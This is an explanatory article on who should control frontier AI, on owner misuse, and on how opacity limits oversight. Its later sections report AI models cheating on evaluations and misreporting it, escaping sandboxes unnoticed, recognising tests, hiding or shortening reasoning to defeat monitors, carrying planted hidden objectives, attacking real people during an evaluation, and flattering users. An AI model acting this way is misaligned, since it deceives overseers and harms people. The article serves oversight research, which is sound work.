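# Government or Private Control of Powerful AI, and the Risk of Misuse When Systems Are Opaque

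## What it means to own, control and misuse an AI system

The debate over government or private control of artificial intelligence (AI) is about who should decide how the most capable AI systems are built and used. Some people fear that companies will accept harm to others in pursuit of revenue, while others fear that government officials will use the systems against citizens, rivals or other countries. The debate mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

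Private companies build nearly all of these models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford HAI, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, a university produced one, and the other seven came from joint projects or other bodies. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list is not a complete count, but companies lead by a wide margin.

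Governments increasingly want some control over AI companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. In the same month, Reuters reported, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Donald Trump both spoke in favour of the state taking shares in AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and said staff were arguing over whether to keep future models in-house. Whoever controls such a company also controls models that outsiders cannot buy or test.

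### How people exercise control over a model

Control is the power to decide what developers train a model to do, who may use it and for what. In practice, different people can hold different parts of this power.

Developers first train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on examples and tasks they have chosen. Whoever picks the examples and decides which answers to reward shapes the model's abilities and habits, including which kinds of request it refuses.

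The finished weights are a file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further, which may remove its refusals. Some developers publish their weights and cannot recall them afterward. More often, the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests and receive answers. Stanford HAI found that 45 of the 95 models from 2025 reached users this way, more than by any other route.

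A deployed model also works under standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, which it receives before the user's request. The developer writes one for its own chat product, and a business that builds a service on the model writes another, within the developer's terms. Users do not normally see the system prompt, and changing it can quickly alter the model's behavior without retraining.

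Control also includes deciding who can use a model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic has also described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). A company that serves a model from its own or rented machines can also easily withdraw access it has granted.

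The owners of those rented machines also have some power. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites public reporting that Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a possible weakness in one of Anthropic's models, and suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI.

Someone who held all of these powers might still not get the conduct they wanted from an opaque model, one whose own makers cannot find out why it acts as it does or what it would do in other circumstances.

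### Ownership without control, and control without ownership

Ownership is legal title to a company or its assets, with a claim on the profits. People usually assume that the owner also makes the decisions, and Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), explains why this is often so. In his example, a power plant sets up next to a coal mine and buys its coal under a long contract, which cannot list every impurity that might turn up. Ten years later, ash proves to be the impurity that matters, and high-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. Since the contract doesn't mention ash, the mine's owner may go on supplying high-ash coal. If the power plant had bought the mine, it could have ordered low-ash coal instead.

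The mine's owner in this story has residual control rights, which are the rights to decide everything that no contract or law has settled in advance. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) treats ownership as the purchase of these rights and points out that when one party buys them, another loses them.

The idea suits AI well, because nobody can list in a contract everything that next year's model will be able to do. Suppose an agency buys access to a model for analysing documents, and a later version is good at breaking into foreign networks. If neither the contract nor the law covers that use, the party holding the weights decides whether to allow it. Hart adds that buying the mine is worth little if its manager is indispensable, since the manager can then demand a high price for cooperating. Similarly, a government that seized an AI company would get the weights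 and the buildings, but the researchers could leave. The Cairo Review gives this as a reason for Beijing to hesitate, since a nationalised laboratory that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

Hart's equation of ownership with residual control works for a mine with a single owner but poorly for a large company whose charter gives the profits to some people and the decisions to others, so the two need separate names. Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1* (2026) in October to register shares for public sale, is a clear example. Its ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each and together hold 49.9% of the vote on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven co-founders jointly vote a single Class F share that carries the other 50.1%. Another special share gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust the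 power to elect and remove a majority of the board. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company set up this body so that its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Neither special share carries any economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. An investor could buy every share on offer to the public and still not choose most of the directors. The trust, however, can dismiss the chief executive only through the board.

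A state can be in the same position as that investor. In August 2025 Intel (2025), the US chipmaker, announced that the federal government would put $8.9 billion into its stock, a stake of about 10%. The Independent reported that Trump said the United States "owns and controls" this part of the company, while Intel described the stake as passive, with no seat on the board. The terms in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) support Intel's description. The Commerce Department must vote its shares as Intel's board recommends, except on matters such as a breach of the agreement or a threat to the company's relationship with the government. By April 2026 the stake was worth about $36 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026). The government therefore had a large financial interest in Intel but almost no formal say in its decisions.

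Informally, the government had more influence over Intel than the agreement gave it. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reported that Intel's chief executive telephoned the Commerce Secretary before the company announced a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, and that the Secretary approved of the idea. Intel's summary of the agreement lists no government right to approve such a sale. But Intel had warned investors in the same filing that its new shareholder also had "substantial additional powers with respect to the laws and regulations" that affect the company. It is hard to tell how far Intel made the call because the government was a large investor, rather than because of its powers as a government.

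The US government held no stake in Anthropic, yet on 12 June 2026 it used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Two weeks later the government let Mythos 5 return to a small approved group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported, and it later withdrew the controls altogether, according to Fox Business. During those weeks the government decided who could use the models, which is a large part of control, but not how Anthropic trained them.

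### The range of arrangements

Nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its key assets to state ownership, is only the far end of a range. The main arrangements are these:

- Unregulated company: the developer decides everything, within the general law that binds any business.
- Regulation: the law imposes duties, such as reporting safety tests, and the company decides the rest.
- Procurement: the state buys access and uses its spending as leverage, as when the Pentagon cut its use of Claude in 2026, according to Axios, in a dispute over limits on military use.
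- Licensing: the company needs the state's permission before it may train, release or export certain models.
- Minority stake: the state holds some of the shares, with whatever votes the terms allow.
- Compelled supply: the state orders a private company to serve it, or to serve it first, under emergency or defence law.
- Full state ownership: the state holds the company and its weights, along with the residual control rights.

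The list runs roughly from less state involvement to more, but more involvement does not always mean more control. The US government's stake in Intel gave it less power over Intel than an export rule gave it over Anthropic. A single company can also fall under several arrangements in the same year, as a regulated firm, a military supplier and the holder of an export licence.

The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will keep adding such powers one by one while leaving the companies in private hands, a process known as soft nationalisation, and will reserve outright seizure for a crisis. It says Beijing has even less need to seize companies, because it can already steer them through party channels, compulsory registration of models and the allocation of computing power. The argument is persuasive about control, but ownership still affects who collects the profits and who decides matters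 the law doesn't settle.

### Owner misuse

Owner misuse is harm that the people who control an AI system cause on purpose or knowingly accept. The term depends on control, not legal ownership, so it covers a minister who directs a privately owned model but not a pensioner who owns ten Anthropic shares.

Many serious harms from AI fall outside the definition. A customer may use a chatbot to write malicious software against the developer's wishes, or a thief may copy the weights and run them elsewhere. There may be an accident that nobody intended or foresaw. A model may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its designers did not intend, and cause harm by acting against its controllers.

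The distinction matters because the remedies differ and can even conflict. Locks and passwords keep out thieves but don't stop a chief executive or a general who is authorized to use the system from misusing it. The conflict is sharper for alignment, the work of making AI do what its designers or users want. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider a future AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. If it is misaligned, it may take power for itself. If it is aligned, the few people in charge of it could use its obedience to take power, openly or by manipulation, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone could be trusted with that much power.

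They think that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, but they don't call the dilemma inescapable, because some approaches could in principle reduce the danger of misalignment without adding to the danger of misuse. Their definition of misuse includes misuse by anyone with access to the system, whereas owner misuse covers only the people in control. The argument applies especially to those people, since they can retrain a model to remove any refusals its developers trained into it.

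One event can also involve both kinds of harm. Some employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety with models that the companies could not reliably contain. If a company released such a model knowing the danger, and the model escaped the company's control, the model's conduct would be misalignment and the decision to release it would be owner misuse.

A company that ships a product it knows to be harmful, because the product earns money, is a borderline case of misuse. Nobody there wants the harm, and knowledge alone cannot be enough to condemn them, since every carmaker knows that some of its customers will die in crashes. It seems reasonable to speak of misuse when the people in charge knew of a specific, serious harm, could have prevented it at a bearable cost, and left it to fall on people who had not agreed to it. Companies seldom seek harm for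 its own sake, so a definition that required purpose would exclude nearly all of them before any comparison with states had begun. That is a reason to accept the broader definition, even though one may object that it covers ordinary product liability and groups a careless chatbot maker with a secret police force.

It is harder to prove what the people in charge knew. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of pushing back against shareholders who raised such issues. The settlement shows that the concerns were costly, but it does not establish what any executive knew.

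The other case is an agency that stays within the law and is still oppressive, such as one that uses AI to combine legally obtained records into a file on everyone who attends a protest. Harm is a better test of misuse here than legality, as it is for companies, whose harmful products may also be legal. Lawmakers wrote many of the limits on agencies when watching everybody would have taken more staff than any agency had. The cost of labour prevented some surveillance that the law allowed, and AI removes that cost. In a dictatorship, the rulers write the law, so a legal test would clear the worst governments. There is a good argument for letting the law decide in a democracy, because elected legislators set the limits and courts enforce them, while an official or supplier who applies a private idea of oppression answers to no voter. Legality therefore still counts as evidence of proper use,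 and it is strong evidence where courts are independent.

The main objection to company control of AI is that pressure from investors and competitors makes companies accept harm to others for the sake of near-term revenue. The main objection to state control is that officials who already command police, prisons and armies will abuse their power by using AI to watch, silence or coerce people, or to stay in office.

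"State" covers both democracies and autocracies, and the charge of misuse applies differently to each. Officials in a democracy face elections, independent courts, a free press and legislators who can summon them. In July 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives questioned the head of the bureau behind the June export controls, as S&P Global (2026) reported, but the order had already had its effect by then. An autocrat faces weaker checks or none, and a private company under an autocrat may have little more freedom to refuse orders than a ministry would. A democratic government can also weaken its courts or press within a few years, and the agencies that obtained powerful models under the old checks would still have them.

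## What can be seen inside a model, and by whom

To prove that an owner has misused an AI system, an outsider has to find out what the system does and what the people in charge know about it. Opacity makes both harder to find out, and it has more than one cause.

### Three forms of opacity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three forms of opacity in machine-learning systems. A company or a state may keep a system secret on purpose. The people it affects may lack the skills to understand it. And the system may have learned to work in a way that does not match human reasoning, so that even specialists cannot explain it. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others.

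Defendants in some US courts have been unable to learn how COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a person will reoffend, arrived at their scores, because its maker treats the formula as a trade secret. Lawmakers or judges can order the company to publish the formula or show it to an expert who must keep it confidential, but such orders tend to come with exceptions. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, points out that the European Union's AI Act allows disclosure only where it is "strictly necessary", does not define the phrase, and lets firms claim trade secrets with little proof.

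Disclosure does little for people who cannot understand what is disclosed. Suppose a city published the code and weights of a model that screens applications for public housing. A family whose application the model rejected could download every file and still not learn why. Burrell proposed teaching programming more widely, but that would take a generation. In the meantime, the family needs an expert who works for them, and a legislator who has to question an AI company needs one too.

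Even experts cannot explain some systems. Tran recalls image classifiers that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Researchers could discover that mistake because people can see and name snow. Neural networks often rely on pixel patterns too faint for anyone to notice, Tran adds, and even full access to a model's weights may not show what caused a particular output. Courts cannot make a company disclose an explanation that nobody has. Researchers can work on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations, or developers can use simpler systems where the stakes are high. Regulators can also judge a system by its results, as they do with medicines whose workings doctors do not fully understand.

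In practice these forms of opacity overlap, and one can serve as an excuse for another. A company that wants to keep its test records private can truthfully say that nobody understands the model, even though the records would still show what its staff had found.

### What an inspector can examine

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues wrote *Loss of Oversight* for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, drawing on interviews with 25 experts. The paper divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigation after something has gone wrong. How much an inspector can learn at each stage depends on the material available.

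A model's outputs are the easiest to get. They include its answers and, when it works as an agent that uses software tools, its actions. An inspector can put thousands of questions to a model and count how often it refuses, lies or favors one side. The count holds for those questions and perhaps for similar ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter, so developers have to rely on samples.

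Asking a model about its own conduct is of limited help. AISI gave five leading models 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

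Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. A monitor, typically another frontier model, can read this text and catch a bad plan before the model acts on it, as UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains. The method still works to some extent. Zvi Mowshowitz, summarizing Google's safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the model's reasoning is readable by default. He adds that Argon can often defeat a monitor when it has reason to, but then does worse on hard tasks.

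Still, written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI tested how often its models could alter their written reasoning when instructed to. For texts of about a thousand tokens (word fragments), GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Models can also solve harder problems without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest research, describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems with no written steps. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes.

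A monitor that cannot see a model's reasoning has only the log of its actions. AISI also tested this kind of monitoring, by having models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off still refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

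Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change with each input. Interpretability researchers record the activations and look for patterns that people can label. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second, smaller network that splits the activations into components, some of which correspond to recognisable topics or ideas. In another method, steering, researchers change the activations slightly to see how the answer changes.

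By 2026 this work could reveal things about a model that its outputs did not. When Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview before its limited release in April, it found internal signs that the model recognised it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests, even where the model had written nothing to suggest this. remio's *Claude Mythos Suspected It Was Being Tested in 29% of Sessions* takes the figure from the company's 303-page system card, the safety document that accompanies a model.

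Interpretability methods cannot yet fully explain why a frontier model does what it does. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) lists several obstacles. A single neuron, one of the network's small computing units, may respond to several unrelated things, and several different explanations may fit the same behavior equally well. The paper also warns of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive account of the model's workings does not hold up under scrutiny. This would be especially harmful in an official audit, where the account would give false reassurance. The paper's claim that interpretability methods do not scale to frontier models is a little less true after Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview, but the methods still take a great deal of computing power and expert time.

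An inspector with a copy of the weights can run as many tests as the budget allows, record every activation, and retrain the model to see whether a suppressed behavior comes back. The inspector can also check that the tested model is the one customers use. But reading the weights directly doesn't help, because they consist of hundreds of billions of numbers or more.

Training data shows what the developers taught and rewarded, so it may contain traces of a disposition that someone planted in the model. Tran notes that nobody can check these datasets in full. Inspectors have to search samples, and what they find depends on how good their search terms are.

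Company records are the remaining source, and they may be the most important one for detecting misuse by a model's owners, because a model's insides cannot show what its owners knew. Records include internal test results, minutes, messages and logs of how staff use the models. Two reviews by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, show what such records can add. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR thought that the report represented the evidence clearly on the whole. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research. METR had seen some non-public material, and in the original version of this review it concluded that Anthropic's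 report did not adequately support the argument. Readers with only the public report could not have used that material to check it.

### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers have tried to measure how useful each kind of access is by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In the best-known exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, one group gave a language model a hidden aim and trained it not to admit to it. The aim was to get high scores from the reward model, which grades answers automatically during training, by exploiting its known biases.

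Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API, as a customer would, and failed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) stresses that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. Four teams and one model are a small sample, but the result weakens the case for giving outside auditors only API access.

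Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the exercise on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*, using 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviors, which it did not disclose when asked directly. The behaviors included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a particular country, a disposition that might one day help someone seize power. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could converse with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each session it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the session as a success if any guess was right.

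The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of sessions with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. This tool had a second model write varied opening passages, made the target continue each one as plain text outside its usual chat format, and gave the auditor all the results. With the tool, the success rate reached 86.6% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but the tool lost most of its advantage on the hardest group.

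Tools that worked on activations did less well. Averaged over five of them, the auditor's success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups and stayed at about 34% on the harder models. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit anywhere. One tool, which steered the target toward honesty, lowered the auditor's success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool that could find good evidence might still not help, because the auditor did not use it, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not draw the right conclusion. A regulator's staff could fail in the same ways, so a legal right to look inside a model is much less useful without people who can use the tools and interpret the evidence.

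A stronger auditor than Haiku would probably score higher. But the researchers had also made sure there was something to find, and ten guesses is generous. In a real audit, an auditor who finds nothing cannot tell whether the model is clean or the problem is well hidden.

### Why a good test result can mislead

In 2015 US regulators caught Volkswagen selling diesel cars with software deliberately designed to detect an emissions test and cut pollution during it. A capable AI model may also behave differently during a test, even if no one intended it to, because it can often tell an artificial setting from a real one.

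UK AISI, for example, places a model in a simulated job as a research assistant at an AI company and watches whether it sabotages safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which includes checks on whether the model can distinguish the simulation from real use. In later tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted sabotage unprompted, but AISI said it could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they recognised an evaluation.

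Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily change its behavior, but testers cannot easily tell whether it has.

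Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, ran preliminary tests on Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage of Anthropic's system card that Igor Ivanov quotes, Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model remarked on the test so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models which reasoned a great deal about their evaluators respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in use, so the tests were still good for ranking models. Such a ranking can help a customer choose between two products, but a regulator can't use it to determine how often a model will misbehave.

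A model can also mistake a real setting for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects it is in one.

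A model may also write down less of its reasoning when it knows it is being monitored. According to Financial Express, GPT-6 Astra in some cases wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring that reasoning. Some of its successful simulated attacks came with no written reasoning, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed them.

### What companies keep back

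The difficulties described so far would remain even if companies kept nothing secret, but secrecy adds to them. The clearest example is METR's work at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and let them interview its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

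Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that information had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

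Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the material is commercially sensitive and that publishing it would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The second reason is serious, but both reasons support redaction, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each counted.

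Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. Earlier in the year, METR studied the danger of AI agents escaping oversight inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no company withheld anything important to the conclusions, apart from what the report notes. That study covered a different subject, perhaps one less useful to competitors.

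METR also has access by invitation. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but that the companies give it access and free use of models. A company that disliked a report could decline to host the next assessment. A government inspector with legal powers would not face that risk, but a state can classify its own files, and the public may then not get even a redacted version.

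Outsiders can see least of the models that companies keep for internal use, because they cannot study even the outputs. The staff who spoke to Mills described such models at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR's report gives more detail on Anthropic's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. These were informal self-reports, but they were double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

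Keeping these models in-house also distorts the public's view of progress. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors) that someone looking only at the public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. The internal models' scores rule that out. Legislators who relied on public benchmarks in the autumn of 2026 would have had an outdated estimate of progress.

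### Who can see what

The people who control a model see far more than anyone else, but not everything. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings, and METR reported that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to fit it together. Developers also do not know everything their models do on company computers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded in the early 2026 study that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

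Legal ownership alone gives little of this access. A shareholder without a seat on the board, including a government with a passive stake like the one in Intel, sees roughly what the public sees. The "owner" in the table below therefore means an owner who also has control, together with the staff who work on the model. The entries in the regulator's column depend heavily on local law. AISI tests leading systems before and after release, according to the UK government, but it works with the developers and cannot compel them.

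The table describes a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can record the activations too, though the training data and the company's records may stay private.

| Material | Owner with control | Regulator or official tester | Customer | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | All, but no one can test every situation | Results of its own tests, sometimes before release | Its own use of the model | Ordinary use and published tests |
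| Written reasoning | In full, though it may leave out what matters | In full, if the developer agrees or the law requires it | Often a summary or nothing | Excerpts in company reports |
| Activations | All, but staff can explain only part of them | Rarely, and usually with the developer's help | None | Findings the company publishes |
| Weights | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Training data | Yes, but too much to read | Samples or descriptions, on request | No | General descriptions |
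| Company records | Yes, though few people see all of them | Whatever law or agreement provides | Contract terms and product documents | Published reports, often with redactions |
| Internal-only models | Yes, but staff are still learning what they can do | By agreement | No, apart from selected testers | News reports and codenames |

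## The case against private control: short-term commercial incentives

The argument that commercial pressure will lead companies to misuse powerful AI has four steps:

1. Investors and managers reward near-term revenue and growth.
2. Some of the harm a model does falls on people who are not its customers, or appears years later, and so costs the company little.
3. A company that delays a product to make it safer loses business to rivals that do not wait.
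4. The people in charge will therefore sometimes cause harm, or knowingly accept it, because it pays.

Only the last step describes owner misuse. The earlier steps do not necessarily lead to it, since people can resist pressure or do harm without knowing it.

### How impatient the money is

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, give a practical reason to expect private developers to focus on the short term. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so its developer has little time to earn the money back. Developers a few months behind also give similar models away. Schneier and Sanders add that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic initially feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI, but later yielded to the same incentives.

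Defenders of private control can answer that investors are more patient than this. A share price reflects the profits expected over many years, and investors have put billions into AI companies hoping for distant returns. Such investors would not want managers to ruin the company's reputation for one good quarter.

Patient investors have reason to prevent harms that will eventually cost the company money. But they lose nothing from harm to people who never find out what happened to them, or who cannot prove it in court. Limited liability adds to the problem. Shareholders can lose only what they put in, so a disaster ten times larger than the company's value costs them no more than one that just wipes it out. Costs that never reach the company therefore matter more than the short-term thinking that critics usually complain about.

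### What economic models predict

Economists have begun to model when a market pushes AI companies to spend on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one company that makes a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. For example, a travel agency might use the model in a customer-service chatbot, and lose reputation or pay a fine if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The model maker first chooses how much to spend on safety training. The firms then bargain with it over fees, add their own safety training and compete for customers.

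In this model, competition leads each agency to aim for more safety training than the agencies would choose together to maximise their joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. If there are five agencies, their products are halfway between unrelated and identical, and accidents halve whenever safety training doubles, Tsoy's formulas put each agency's target at about one and a half times the level that would maximise joint profit.

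The model maker's safety training benefits every agency, but the maker bargains with each one separately and recovers only part of the benefit in fees. It therefore has less reason to spend on this training, and may spend less than the agencies would jointly be willing to pay.

The favorable result about competition also depends on the agencies paying for their accidents. If they bear only a quarter of the cost, perhaps because most customers never learn that the advice was wrong, the same formulas give a target half as high. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that AI does not let one firm drive the others out of business.

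*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a market with a regulator, a developer of a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist that adapts the model for some use. The developer and the specialist share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product. A rule that sets a low safety standard for the specialist alone can make the product less safe.

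An example with invented numbers shows how. Each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds half a unit, the product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company earns 0.75. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.9. The developer can add nothing, because the specialist must make up the whole amount. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the specialist's falls to 0.09, and the product is less safe. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off.

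Tsoy did not find the backfiring effect. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards for either level never reduce safety spending, although strict ones may push the model maker out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier work's simpler cost assumptions and lack of direct competition among specialists. Neither model is a forecast, but in both, the company that makes the underlying AI model, and so has the most control over it, can gain by leaving safety to others.

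*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) considers a danger that affects the whole economy at once. Firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the real work. As agents divert more, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable. Because the agents also value the firm's profit, some of them return to useful work.

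However, diversion also raises the chance of a common loss. That loss cuts profits but not the agents' reward for the unauthorised task, so useful work becomes less attractive and diversion can grow. The economy may settle at a low or a high level of diversion. When deciding how much AI capacity to install, each owner treats the chance of disaster as fixed, because one firm barely changes it. In the basic model, owners together install too much, but in an example with two industries they can install too little in one of them. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied little diversion for now.

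These agents are dangerous because they are misaligned, not because their owners misuse them, but the reasoning about owners applies to any danger that many companies create together. A well-meaning chief executive would face the same incentives as a callous one.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI had to choose between user numbers and its own staff's doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

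OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery back. Before launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and it went ahead with the launch.

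*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in The New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that people who tried the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o were more likely to come back daily, a measure that had become important to the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to the version but was overruled. OpenAI was already working on a test for flattery, and Anthropic had built one in 2022, so OpenAI could have waited for its own without giving up much. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which is close to what its critics say about the whole industry.

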